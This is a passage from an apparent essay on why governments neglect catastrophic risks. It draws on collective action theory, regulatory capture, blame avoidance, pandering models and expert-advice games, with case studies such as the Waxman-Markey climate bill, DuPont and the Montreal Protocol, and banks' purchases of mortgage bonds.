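Firms are also tempted to let others pay for lobbying, but less strongly. Olson (2008) summarised his argument in *collective action*, an economics dictionary entry. In a group of ten identical members, each gets a tenth of the benefit of whatever it does for the group, compared with a millionth in a group of a million. Ten firms can also see who isn't paying and bargain with them. In a very large group, one member's refusal to pay makes no noticeable difference to anyone else, so the others have no reason to bargain with it. If one firm is much bigger than the others, it may pay for the lobbying alone while the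 rest benefit for free.

Some large groups do organise, by using what Olson called selective incentives, which reward or punish members according to whether they contribute. Unions have made membership a condition of employment. American farm organisations deduct dues from the rebates farm cooperatives pay their members, and doctors' associations offer journals, referrals and insurance. Olson noted that most consumers, taxpayers and unemployed people belong to no organisation of this kind.

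### Who would lobby against a catastrophe

Each person a government could protect from catastrophe has far more than $50 at stake. Shulman and Thornley cautiously estimate that their package would bring $646 billion in benefits, or almost $2,000 per American. But if lobbying for the package worked as in the example, a $10 donation would still return only four hundredths of a cent to the donor, because 330 million people share the benefit.

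These people are also harder to organise than consumers, because nobody knows who they are. Bereaved families often campaign for better safety after a disaster, but after successful prevention nobody can tell who would have died. Some of the beneficiaries aren't born yet, so they can't vote or pay dues. Most of the five billion deaths in Shulman and Thornley's definition of a global catastrophe would occur outside the United States, among people who can't vote there.

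Olson's argument explains neglect best when prevention would impose large costs on a small group. Laboratories, for example, have an obvious reason to oppose a rule that makes them handle dangerous pathogens more carefully. The argument applies less well to a stockpile of protective equipment, because the taxpayers who pay for it are as dispersed as the people it protects, and the manufacturers have good reason to lobby for it. If a government neglects the stockpile, the more likely reason is that other claimants on the budget lobby harder.

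### How interests reach officials

George Stigler used this logic in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) to explain whom regulators serve. He wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. This is the classic statement of *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in his article.

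Stigler thought of political parties as sellers who need votes and resources. An industry can pay them with campaign contributions, as AI companies and their investors did before the 2026 midterm elections, or by raising funds and employing party workers. It can also reward individual politicians. Stigler suspected that so many politicians were lawyers because every company needs lawyers and can send business to a congressman's firm. If the congressman were a doctor, the company would have to bribe him. ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, adds that companies can offer politicians jobs after they leave politics.

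Lobbyists can also threaten politicians. Stigler imagined a representative who denies ten large industries their special favours. All ten will work to elect someone more obliging, and the representative can't rely on the voters who dislike those favours, because few of them care enough about any one favour to base their vote on it.

Industries also supply information to officials, who often depend on a company for facts about its products. The company can choose which facts to emphasise. This makes it harder to separate bad incentives from bad reasoning as explanations of neglect. A regulator who has heard only reassuring evidence is ignorant of the risk because someone profits from her ignorance. In the model from the first section, lobbying can reduce both *k*, the chance that officials understand a risk, and *m*, the chance that they act on what they understand.

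Stigler's evidence came mostly from industries that used regulation against competitors. In the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, which were taking business from the railways. Trucks competed best over short distances, and Stigler found stricter limits in states where the average rail journey was short. Limits were looser where many farmers owned trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler's other statistical test, on the licensing of occupations such as barbers and vets, gave much weaker results. A later critic in ProMarket complained that Stigler overclaimed by writing "as a rule".

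Using a regulator to keep out rivals is different from persuading it to tolerate danger, which people often say happened with Japan's nuclear regulator before the Fukushima accident. But even useful safety rules can benefit the largest firms. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) reports examples from the economist Sam Peltzman: large drug companies can afford the trials that American law requires much more easily than small innovators, and the cost of the banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis drove many smaller banks out of business.

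Stigler thought it pointless for reformers to "preach to the commissioners" who regulated the railways, or to the politicians who appointed them, because the commissioners would change only if their political support changed and their rewards no longer depended on serving the railways. On this view, giving a captured regulator a better forecast would be equally pointless.

### What lobbying did to a climate bill

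In the summer of 2009 the House of Representatives passed the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. Democrats withdrew it from the Senate a year later, a few votes short of passage. Meng, in *Political lobbying and climate policy*, reports that companies spent over $700 million lobbying on the bill, about 14% of all lobbying spending in 2009 and 2010. In a 2019 article, he and his fellow economist Ashwin Rode tried to work out what that money achieved.

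American lobbying records show what a company spent, but not how much it stood to gain or lose from the bill. Meng and Rode inferred this from how each company's share price moved when the bill's chances of passing changed, using prices in a prediction market to track those chances. For example, if a rise in the chance of passage from 50% to 60% lowered a company's share price by 0.5%, a rise from 0% to 100%, ten times as large, would lower it by about 5%.

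*Lobbying against key US climate regulation 'cost society $60bn', study finds* (Gabbatiss, 2019) lists Boeing, Marathon Oil, Walmart and Ford among the companies that stood to lose from the bill, and General Electric and the Pacific Gas and Electric Company among those that stood to gain. The two sides spent similar amounts, but those that stood to lose lobbied more effectively. Meng and Rode put their results into a model in which each company lobbies for its own profit, and estimated that all the lobbying together cut the bill's chance of passing by 13 percentage points, from 55% to 42% (Big Think, *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*). Earlier research implied that the bill would have avoided $467 billion of climate damage worldwide, and 13% of that is about $60 billion.

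The bill might have failed even without lobbying. On these estimates, it would fail 58 times in 100 with lobbying and 45 times without it. If lobbying never turned a failure into a success, it made the difference in 13 of the 58 failures, or 22%. Meng mentions other common explanations for the bill's failure, including the death of Senator Edward Kennedy, which ended the Democrats' filibuster-proof majority, and President Obama's decision to put health care first. The 13-point difference also depends on the model, because nobody can observe what the bill's chances would have been without lobbying.

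The study is also an imperfect test of Olson's argument, because it compares two groups that could both organise: companies that expected to lose and companies that expected to gain. Meng and Rode suggest that the losers may have organised better, known more about the bill's effects or lobbied on related issues at the same time, but their data could not show which. Their 55% is the bill's chance of passing if no company had lobbied. If the people the bill would have protected had also lobbied in proportion to their $467 billion stake, that chance might have been much higher. The 13 points may therefore greatly understate how much the public's failure to organise reduced the bill's chance of passing.

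Under a cap-and-trade scheme, a government can sell permits or give them away. Meng and Rode's model also implies that giving more free permits to the companies most likely to fight the bill would have weakened the opposition and raised the bill's chance of passing. The public would have lost the revenue from selling them, and voters might have resented paying off polluters, but that loss could have been small compared with $467 billion of climate damage.

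### When dispersed interests win

The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought theories of capture were misguided and sent students into government agencies to test them, according to Contemporary Thinkers' page on the resulting 1980 book, *The Politics of Regulation*. *Models of Regulation*, DeLong's (1982) review of the book, reports that Wilson found capture much too simple an explanation. Wilson instead sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. The examples in the table come from a Stanford University teaching slide, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*.

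| Benefits | Costs | Wilson's term | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersed | Dispersed | Majoritarian politics | Increases in welfare |
| Concentrated | Concentrated | Interest-group politics | Telecommunications |
| Concentrated | Dispersed | Client politics | Rivers and harbours |
| Dispersed | Concentrated | Entrepreneurial politics | Closing loopholes |

A rule that makes a few companies pay to reduce a catastrophic risk belongs in the last row. The United States has strict laws on car safety and air pollution, even though such rules would almost never pass if Olson's logic were the whole story. Wilson argued that a political entrepreneur, such as a senator or a campaigner, uses a scandal or crisis to rouse the public and put the industry on the defensive. Ralph Nader did this for car safety in the 1960s. The entrepreneur does the work for fame, votes or conviction, so millions of people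 don't each have to contribute.

Policy entrepreneurs need a disaster they can cite, though, and the experts who warned about California's levees had none until Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans. Someone campaigning for protection against an engineered pandemic may not have a comparable disaster to cite until it is too late.

DeLong also relays the legal scholar Peter Schuck's question about what happens when nobody knows who will bear the costs or enjoy the benefits. Such uncertainty is common with new technologies. Companies that can't tell whether a rule will hurt them have less reason to fight it, so ideas can have more influence. Wilson thought ideas mattered even without such uncertainty. When an agency has a real choice, he wrote, the decision depends heavily on what its leaders learned in college "a decade or two earlier". If so, teaching future officials about catastrophic risk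 could change policy even if their incentives stayed the same, though it would take a long time.

### How DuPont came to support the ozone treaty

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosol sprays. The treaty benefited people everywhere, including future generations, while only a few large chemical companies made CFCs. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces how DuPont, the largest producer, came to support the treaty.

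At first DuPont behaved as Olson and Stigler would expect. After two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, the company helped fund several years of research and told Congress it was safe to wait two or three years for the results. It also warned that CFC-related industries employed more than 200,000 Americans. But consumers stopped buying CFC aerosols, and federal agencies then moved to phase out most of them. This left American producers with more capacity than they could use, and CFC prices stayed flat in real terms for over a decade.

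In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which alarmed the public more than a gradual decline could have. DuPont's own scientists concluded in 1986 that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss. The company also expected strict American rules and preferred an international treaty that would bind its European competitors too.

By then DuPont could also see a profit in regulation. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much as CFCs, but nobody would buy them while CFCs were available. They were also hard to make, so DuPont would face fewer competitors. Maxwell and Briscoe describe alliances between environmentalists and firms that gain from regulation as coalitions of "the green and the greedy". Buyers had little reason to resist because the chemical was only a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. In Wilson's terms, the politics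 had moved from entrepreneurial towards client politics, because the costs were now spread across everyone who bought a refrigerator while much of the gain went to a few producers.

DuPont's managers said they had simply followed the science, and the evidence doesn't rule this out. When the National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimates of ozone loss in the early 1980s, DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes. In 1988 a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within a week the company announced it would stop making CFCs. But it had already been planning the move to substitutes for two years. DuPont's information and its incentives improved together, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that political pressure, scientific knowledge and economic incentives were all necessary.

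They were pessimistic about repeating the success with climate change, because its costs would fall heavily on particular industries. A treaty may not have to wait until an industry already has a profitable alternative, though their account might suggest that it does. Dugoua (2025), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, found that the Montreal Protocol itself increased research and innovation on alternatives. A summary of her research with the same title says that almost all of this work came after the treaty. However, according to Dialogue Earth, DuPont had identified HFC-134a, later the leading substitute, in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980.

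These accounts are compatible, since a company can have a promising molecule without having a product. DuPont had dropped its research because it saw no market for expensive substitutes, and the treaty created one. This makes the case more encouraging for other risks, because a modest first agreement can give companies a reason to develop alternatives, and those companies may then support stricter rules. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production entirely by 2000, and the next year DuPont's executives urged the American government to go faster.

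DuPont didn't get everything it wanted. In 1990 Congress taxed its windfall profits from CFCs and limited some of the substitutes it hoped to sell, partly because environmental groups had campaigned for these measures.

### Winning legitimacy

In *Strength in Numbers*, Trumbull (2012) argues that dispersed interests win quite often and that Olson's followers have misread the history. He thinks persuading legislators that a demand is legitimate is harder than organising. Activists, regulators and some companies win that legitimacy by forming coalitions around a story about the public interest, such as protecting people from harm. His main examples are farm policy in Europe and drug policy in the United States, where he finds that industry had less power than people think. According to Resilience's *The logic of collective action* (2013), Trumbull's book led the writer Jonathan Rauch to consider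 whether Olson was wrong or whether history had weakened Olson's argument.

The Montreal Protocol fits Trumbull's account well, but it also shows how much such a coalition can depend on a company with something to gain. His argument is a good reason not to assume that industry always wins, but it is weaker evidence about catastrophic risk, because shoppers, borrowers and patients already exist and can describe what has happened to them. It is also hard to say who won on American drug policy, since strict testing protects patients, as activists wanted, but on Peltzman's account also protects large drug companies from small ones.

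### Too much regulation and too little

Interest-group politics can produce too much regulation as well as too little. *Self-Governance, Robust Political Economy, and the Reform of Public Administration* (Tarko, 2021) argues that agencies tend to over-regulate private goods, such as medicines, and under-regulate public goods, such as clean air. Companies that already sell a private good welcome rules that keep out competitors. In 35 American states, for example, anyone opening a hospital or clinic must first show that the area needs it, and Tarko says that existing hospitals must give permission. With public goods, companies gain by passing risks on to everyone else. Tarko's main example is the legal cap on damages for oil spills, which lets a company keep all the profit from risky drilling while taxpayers bear part of the cost of an accident.

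He argues that poor feedback pushes agencies in the same two directions. If the Food and Drug Administration approves a harmful drug, there is a scandal, but few people notice when it delays a good one. After an oil spill, most people blame the company rather than the environmental regulator, but they readily blame environmental rules for lost business.

Tarko reaches these conclusions from theory and a few examples, without measuring how much regulation would be right. The oil-spill cap is a poor example of a failing agency, since Congress sets such limits. For public goods, he prefers moving regulation to the states, which would not suit pandemics or nuclear war. He himself treats global warming and atmospheric nuclear tests as exceptions.

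His distinction is still useful, because preventing a pandemic involves both public and private goods. Tarko's argument predicts that safety rules will be too weak at laboratories that study dangerous viruses, because safety there is a public good, and that vaccines will be approved too slowly, because they are private goods. Shulman and Thornley's package includes prototype vaccines, and a government that paid for them could still lose months in a pandemic waiting for its own regulator to approve them.

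## Blame, credit and the use of expert advice inside government

Even a regulator whom no lobbyist contacts has to consider what people might blame her for, and this could produce the delays in drug approval that Tarko describes. Suppose a new drug would save 1,000 patients a year and kill 20, and she expects each death from delay to bring her only 1% as much blame as a death from the drug. She would then delay, because she expects a year's delay to bring her as much blame as ten deaths from the drug, which is half the blame she expects for approving it.

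These numbers are invented, but the regulator in the example knows them exactly, so a better clinical trial would not change her decision. Asking for one might even help her delay it, since nobody gets into trouble for requesting more evidence.

### Why officials fear acting more than waiting

The political scientist Kent Weaver (1986) argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that most politicians, rather like this regulator, care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. Politicians therefore keep awkward questions off the agenda, find scapegoats and pass decisions to someone else. They also give up discretion that could have earned them credit, which may be one reason they sometimes hand powers to independent agencies.

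American officials learned in 1976 that they could be blamed for acting against a possible pandemic. After a new strain of swine flu killed a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey, President Ford's government set out to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people were vaccinated, but the pandemic never came. The vaccine appeared to cause about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or some 400 cases in all. The government stopped the programme that December, and the next administration removed the head of the Centers for Disease Control. Stopping made sense once the virus had failed to spread, but the officials got no credit for preparing for a pandemic that could have harmed far more than 400 people.

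An official who ignores a threat may face much more blame if the disaster happens than she would for taking precautions. But a pandemic with a 1% chance of striking each year has only about a 3% chance of striking during her three years in the job. If precautions are certain to bring her some blame this year, she gains by taking them only if she expects to be blamed more than 33 times as much for a pandemic, even if the precautions would work perfectly.

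Politicians may overestimate the advantages of dodging blame, much as the legislators mistakenly believed that voters care more about relief than preparedness. In survey experiments, Miller and Reeves (2022), in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, found that elected executives who accepted blame during a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it, mainly because they looked like better leaders. However, the experiments compared only responses to a crisis that had already begun, so they don't show that a politician does better to accept blame for an unpopular precaution than to avoid the precaution.

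Blame also affects what politicians can agree on. Weaver (2013), in *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap*, argued that politics tends towards stalemate when it consists mostly of attacks on opponents. Stalemate does little harm to existing programmes, but it can block new measures against catastrophic risk because these need a positive decision.

### When an informed leader follows the voters' mistake

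A leader may believe her advisers and still ignore them. In 2001 the political scientists Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts published a model of *pandering*, which means choosing the policy voters currently believe is right over the one the leader's own information favours. Voters in the model want a competent leader, but they may have to judge her competence by her choice of policy before its results are known.

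Suppose a president can spend a fund on either airport security or pandemic preparation. Voters think there is a 70% chance that airport security would protect more people. Half of all presidents are skilled and always know which choice is better. The other half are unskilled and get advice that is right 80% of the time. Voters can't tell the two kinds apart. If 100 presidents of each kind all follow their information, they will choose as follows.

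| Choice | Skilled presidents | Unskilled presidents | Share who are skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport security | 70 | 62 | 53% |
| Pandemic preparation | 30 | 38 | 44% |

Airport security is usually the better choice, so most of the mistakes unskilled presidents make are choosing pandemic preparation when airport security would have been better. They therefore choose pandemic preparation more often than skilled presidents do, and choosing it makes a president look slightly less competent. If the challenger has a 50% chance of being skilled, voters should re-elect a president who chose airport security and replace one who chose pandemic preparation, unless they learn which policy was better.

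Suppose an unskilled president's advisers recommend pandemic preparation. They are right in 24 of the 38 cases where they recommend it (63%), so she knows more than the voters and should follow the advice. But she will then win only if voters learn before the election that she was right, whereas if she chooses airport security, she will win unless they learn that she was wrong. Her chances therefore depend on how likely voters are to find out in time.

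| Chance that voters find out before the election | Re-election chance with pandemic preparation | Re-election chance with airport security |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 94% |
| 50% | 32% | 68% |
| 90% | 57% | 43% |

Following the advice gives her the better chance of re-election only if voters are at least 79% likely to find out. If the yearly risk of a pandemic is 1%, the chance that one will test her choice during a four-year term is about 4%. Snyder (2011) gives "When in doubt, do the popular thing" as the lesson for politicians in an account of Shotts's research written for Stanford's business school.

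Snyder's example is Earl Warren, who faced re-election as governor of California in 1950. His opponent made an issue of Communist influence in the state, and polls showed the public was frightened. Warren proposed making all state employees swear they were not Communists, although seven months earlier he had denounced a similar oath for university teachers. According to Shotts, Warren's later writings show that he knew the oath violated the spirit of the First Amendment and probably wouldn't work.

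A president has reason to pander only if voters clearly think one policy is more likely to be right, she wants to win badly enough to accept a policy she thinks is probably worse, and the race is close. If voters thought airport security and pandemic preparation equally likely to be right, neither choice would make her look less competent. If voters will learn nothing before election day, a challenger with less than a 44% chance of being skilled loses whatever the president does, and one with more than a 53% chance wins, so in either case she may as well follow her advisers.

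Evidence from real presidents supports the condition about close races. Canes-Wrone and Shotts studied 235 presidential budget proposals from 1972 to 1999. As Newswise reported in 2004, they found that presidents whose approval ratings were well above or below average were the most willing to take unpopular positions. A popular president can lose some support and still win, and one who expects to lose has little reason to avoid an unpopular position.

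Rational voters would also limit pandering. Suppose unskilled presidents ignored the advice to prepare for pandemics in 8 of the 38 cases. Thirty skilled and thirty unskilled presidents would then choose pandemic preparation, and the choice would no longer make a president look less competent. If more of them ignored the advice, choosing preparation would become a sign of skill. So even if voters learn nothing before the election, presidents in this example would ignore good advice only about a fifth of the time. This differs from Gailmard and Patty's model, in which spending on prevention looks more corrupt as honest politicians stop doing it. If voters dislike the unpopular choice and don't think about why a president might have made it, pandering could be far more common.

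A more attentive press usually reduces pandering but can increase it. Shotts and Scott Ashworth showed in a later model that if journalists sometimes condemn a good decision by mistake, a president has more reason to avoid unpopular decisions they might criticise. A press that criticises a president only when the evidence against her is overwhelming can leave her freer to make the right decision.

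Attention from voters has similarly mixed effects. Devdariani's 2022 thesis, *Agency Problems in Political Science*, which includes a chapter written with Alexander Hirsch, extends the 2001 model to voters who must make an effort to learn how a policy turned out. These voters usually look harder at unpopular policies. This can help a president whose unpopular choice was right, but it can also lead a president who is ahead in the race to choose the popular policy because nobody will examine it.

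Pandering can also affect what officials tell each other. *Individual accountability, collective decision-making* describes a model of a legislature in which politicians each have some private evidence about which policy is best and discuss it before they decide. Under some conditions, a politician will misrepresent this evidence to persuade colleagues to adopt the policy popular with voters. The legislature may then choose badly even though its members together had the right information.

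### What an adviser can make a minister believe

An adviser who never faces voters may still have reason to mislead a minister. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied an expert who knows something a decision-maker doesn't and wants a somewhat different decision. They showed that the expert can credibly pass on only a coarse version of the information, which becomes coarser as the expert's and decision-maker's aims move apart.

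Suppose the danger from a new virus is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. A minister wants her spending to match the danger, so a danger of 40 calls for spending of 40. Her chief scientist knows the danger exactly, but he cares more about safety and always wants her to spend ten points more than she would choose. He can tell her anything, and she can't check it.

If the minister believed whatever number the adviser gave, he would add ten to it. She would expect this and subtract ten, so he would have reason to add still more, and she therefore can't trust precise numbers. But he can credibly tell her whether the danger is "low", meaning below 30, or "high", meaning above 30. She spends 15 if he says it is low and 65 if he says it is high, the middle of each range. When the danger is exactly 30, he would like her to spend 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. He prefers 15 when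 the danger is below 30 and 65 when it is above, so he has no reason to lie.

The scientist can't make a third grade, such as "extreme", credible. If the minister spent more when he used that word, he would also use it for dangers that were merely high. So she will spend 65 whether the danger is 35 or 95. This is especially worrying for catastrophic risks, because he can't get her to respond more strongly to them than to moderate dangers.

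The next table shows how much the scientist can convey to the minister as the gap between their aims grows, assuming they use the most informative set of messages available. The typical error is the square root of the minister's average squared error.

| Extra spending the scientist wants | Grades of danger he can convey | Minister's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Exact number | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 |
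| 10 | 2 | 18 |
| 25 or more | 1, so he conveys nothing | 29 |

Better analysts would not fix this, because the scientist already knows the danger exactly. Even if his knowledge were imperfect and a forecasting team improved it, he would still have only two credible messages. Narrowing the gap between his aims and the minister's would help much more. If elections rewarded the minister for prevention, she might want to spend nearly as much as he does, and with a gap of only 2 he could convey five grades of danger. Raising officials' willingness to act (*m* in the first section's model) would then also improve their understanding (*k*).

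A minister could instead appoint an adviser who shares her current aims. He would be candid with her, but if those aims include avoiding trouble before the next election, she would know more about the danger and still have little reason to reduce it.

The result applies to claims that the minister can't check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes this case from *games of persuasion*, in which an adviser can withhold evidence but can't lie about it. A scientist who can show the minister laboratory results doesn't need her to trust his word. A good forecasting record could help for the same reason, although success in forecasting ordinary outbreaks is weaker evidence that he can forecast an unprecedented one.

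Devdariani's thesis, whose main application is federal advisory committees, suggests another remedy. In his model, a biased adviser has private information and can also pay for an investigation whose results everyone will see. The decision-maker does better by setting formal requirements for this investigation. An adviser who reports the lower of two possible values needs only a modest investigation, while one who reports the higher value must conduct the fullest possible one. Under such a rule, the minister's scientist could raise the alarm only by committing to a thorough public study, which he would be less willing to do if he were exaggerating.

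In *Communication with endogenous information acquisition*, Pei (2015) found that an adviser may pass on everything she knows when she must first spend time or money to learn it. Such an adviser has no reason to gather details that she could not credibly report. A government may therefore lack important details because nobody thought they were worth collecting.

### Holding officials to results or to methods

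Officials might reason better if they had to answer for their judgements. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed experiments and found that accountability can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. People think most carefully when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it to a well-informed audience that wants accuracy and whose views they don't know. When they do know the audience's views, they often adopt them, and civil servants usually know what their minister hopes to hear.

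Managers have shown the same tendency in a more realistic setting. *Do the Right Thing* reports an experiment in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

Officials who make forecasts can be judged on whether they were right (*outcome accountability*) or on whether they can show that they used a good method, even if events prove them wrong (*process accountability*). Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, report that process accountability mostly produces better results in laboratory experiments. People who must justify their methods search for information more thoroughly, give better-calibrated probabilities and are less likely to keep putting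 money into a failing project. One proposed reason is that outcome accountability makes people anxious without giving them guidance on how to do better.

Patil and colleagues doubt that these results carry over to real organisations. Experimenters usually ask participants to justify their methods without saying which methods they approve of, so participants have to think hard about what any reasonable person would accept. An official knows which procedures her department approves of and can protect herself by following them, even if they are bad. Other differences in how the experiments treated the two groups may also have affected the results. Participants who answered for their methods usually expected an interview, which may have made them feel respected, while some of those who answered for outcomes were simply offered money for correct answers.

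A longer and more realistic test favoured accountability for outcomes. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, studied 1,850 people in the fourth year of IARPA's forecasting tournament. Over ten months from August 2014, participants could answer 137 questions about world events, such as whether the World Health Organization would report an Ebola case in the European Union before June 2015. All received the same 90-minute training before Chang and colleagues randomly assigned them to one of three kinds of accountability.

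The outcome group received scores for accuracy. The process group received scores for their methods, based on how often they updated their forecasts and followed news links, and on how useful other forecasters found their explanations. A hybrid group received both kinds of score. Chang and colleagues then measured everyone's accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst. A forecaster who gives an event a 75% chance scores 0.125 if it happens.

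| Accountable for | Brier score of the group's average forecast |
|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 |
| Both | 0.297 |
| Process | 0.330 |

A forecaster would score 0.277 on a yes-or-no question by giving the right answer a 63% chance and 0.330 by giving it 59%, so the difference was useful but not dramatic. Forecasters under outcome accountability also did better than those under no accountability, scoring 0.28 compared with 0.41. That comparison is less reliable because the two groups were not well matched, although their difference in training probably didn't explain the result. Forecasters under process accountability, however, wrote explanations that did more to improve other people's forecasts.

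For a government, this suggests scoring officials on accuracy and asking them to explain their reasoning so that colleagues can learn from it. But outcome accountability works only when the outcomes are known. Tournament participants saw about three of their questions resolved each month, while an official who plans for a once-in-a-century pandemic will probably retire without learning whether her plan was good. A ministry can score her forecasts of smaller events, such as whether an outbreak will cross a border, but for the catastrophe itself it can judge only her methods. It may then reward her for agreeing with her colleagues, and a British inquiry found groupthink in the country's pandemic planning.

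The tournament also removed the conflict between accuracy and popularity, because its organisers wanted accurate forecasts. Chang and colleagues point out that if an audience rewarded funny explanations, forecasters would write funny ones. Similarly, a minister who wants reassurance could get it from forecasters with the same training and scoring system. So a forecasting programme will improve decisions only if the people who receive the forecasts also reward accuracy, even when it is inconvenient.

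### Why regulatory review overlooks inaction

American regulatory review covers only the rules that agencies propose. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, argues that this review therefore misses the most important decision about catastrophic risks, which is usually the decision not to act. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office in charge of the reviews, has very little influence over what agencies choose to work on.

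An agency has plenty of reasons not to propose rules. To make one, it must collect data, take public comments, satisfy OIRA and defend the rule in court, where judges may strike it down after years of work. An agency that proposes nothing avoids almost all of this. In theory, a court can order it to act, but the provision that allows this places such a heavy burden on those who sue that Livermore calls it "nearly a dead letter". He notes that inaction can bring harsh criticism after a visible disaster, such as the contamination of drinking water in Flint, Michigan. For rare catastrophes, that criticism may come decades too late to influence the agency.

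The system would make sense if agencies naturally did too much. The economist William Niskanen argued that agency heads want ever larger budgets and powers because these bring higher pay and prestige. If so, agencies would propose every worthwhile rule along with many bad ones, and OIRA would only need to block the bad ones. Livermore replies that an agency head's pay depends little on the agency's budget, and that many agency heads would rather avoid the controversy that larger powers bring. He thinks agencies sometimes do too much and sometimes too little, but expects them to do too little about catastrophic risks.

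Livermore gives three reasons for this. First, nobody is clearly responsible. Authority over pandemics is split between cities, states and several federal agencies, and in 2022 no agency had taken the lead on advanced AI or bioengineering. Agencies can easily shift the blame to one another, because nobody can say which of them should have written the missing rule. Second, most of the people at risk can't vote. Third, people often ignore very small probabilities and avoid thinking about frightening events, although he acknowledges that vivid dangers can also make them worry too much. His account combines the incentive and reasoning explanations, and adds a legal gap that neither fully covers.

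Livermore considers improvements to cost-benefit methods less urgent because he thinks many measures against catastrophic risk would pass the existing tests if anyone applied them. Shulman and Thornley's calculation gives this view some support. The existing methods can still produce strange results: at a discount rate of 5%, preventing a trillion dollars of harm 500 years from now is worth only about $25 today.

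To remedy this, Livermore proposes a Catastrophic Risk Review, which the president would start by executive order, and he drafted wording for that order. OIRA would convene a working group, and each agency would submit a plan for identifying and examining the catastrophic risks within its remit. After public comment, and within 300 days of the order, the group would recommend new regulations or laws. It could also suggest research funding or changes to cost-benefit methods. The first review would deal with the backlog of neglected risks, and later reviews would keep the work up to date. Livermore wants Congress to provide extra money for this because OIRA is already understaffed.

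OIRA has pushed agencies to act before. Under George W. Bush, it sent a dozen public "prompt letters" asking them to consider particular measures. Perhaps the most successful letter, in Livermore's view, urged the Food and Drug Administration to go ahead with a rule requiring food labels to show trans fats. Under Barack Obama, OIRA had agencies review their existing rules, and they identified several hundred changes that promised billions of dollars in savings. Livermore admits that neither effort had overwhelming results, and that the work may have taken staff away from something more valuable.

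These precedents also show how much the review would depend on politics. Livermore writes that the Bush administration wanted to avoid looking too hostile to regulation, while Obama's wanted to answer complaints that agencies regulated too much. A president who saw no political advantage in a catastrophic risk review could decline to order one or ignore its findings.

Agencies might also be less than honest in the review, since they would be telling OIRA about risks they had neglected, and a frank report could bring them criticism and extra work. As in Crawford and Sobel's model, OIRA should not expect full candour from an agency whose aims differ from its own. Public comments would help, because outside scientists could point to risks that an agency had left out.

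Livermore's draft order does not require agencies to respond to the working group's recommendations. Requiring a response would make the review more of an incentive reform. If an agency had to publish its reasons for rejecting a recommendation, journalists and opponents could use them to criticize the agency after a disaster, and its leaders would have to weigh that risk before deciding to do nothing.

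## Mistaken belief as the rival cause

An official who sincerely believes a disaster won't happen will neglect it whatever her incentives are, because fear of blame only motivates people who think it might happen. The strongest evidence that sincere but mistaken beliefs can do great damage comes from banking, where researchers could compare what people did at work with what they did with their own money.

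### What the bankers bought

When American house prices fell in 2007 and 2008, banks held over a trillion dollars of mortgage-backed securities, bonds that pay investors out of the repayments on thousands of home loans. Doubts about these bonds set off a panic in which banks stopped lending to each other. Many people concluded that bankers had known the bonds were dangerous and bought them anyway, because they would collect bonuses while prices rose and governments would rescue their banks if prices fell. The economist Russ Roberts, for example, blames incentives in *How Perverted Incentives Caused the Financial Crisis*.

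The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and his co-author Wladimir Kraus argue in *Engineering the Financial Crisis* (2011) that the bankers didn't know how risky the bonds were because they trusted the high ratings, as did the regulators who encouraged banks to buy them.

Their main evidence is the bonds that banks chose. On their blog, Causes of the Crisis (2009), they report that 93% of the mortgage-backed securities banks bought were either rated AAA, the top rating, or guaranteed by Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies that investors expected the government to stand behind. These bonds paid the least interest, so a banker who cared only about this year's bonus should have bought riskier ones.

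Capital rules complicate the comparison. Regulators make banks fund part of each investment with capital, which is shareholders' money that can absorb losses. Under the Recourse Rule, which American regulators adopted in 2001, banks needed only $2 of capital for every $100 of AAA or AA mortgage bonds, compared with $4 for ordinary mortgages and $8 for business loans. A banker might therefore accept a low-paying bond because it tied up so little capital. Combining these requirements with the mid-2006 yields reported on Causes of the Crisis shows how much this mattered.

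| Bond | Yearly interest above Treasury bonds, per $100 | Capital needed per $100 | Extra interest per $100 of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac | $0.09 | $2 | $4.50 |
| AAA | $0.18 | $2 | $9.00 |
| AA | $0.32 | $2 | $16.00 |
| A | $0.54 | $4 | $13.50 |
| BBB | $1.54 | $8 | $19.25 |

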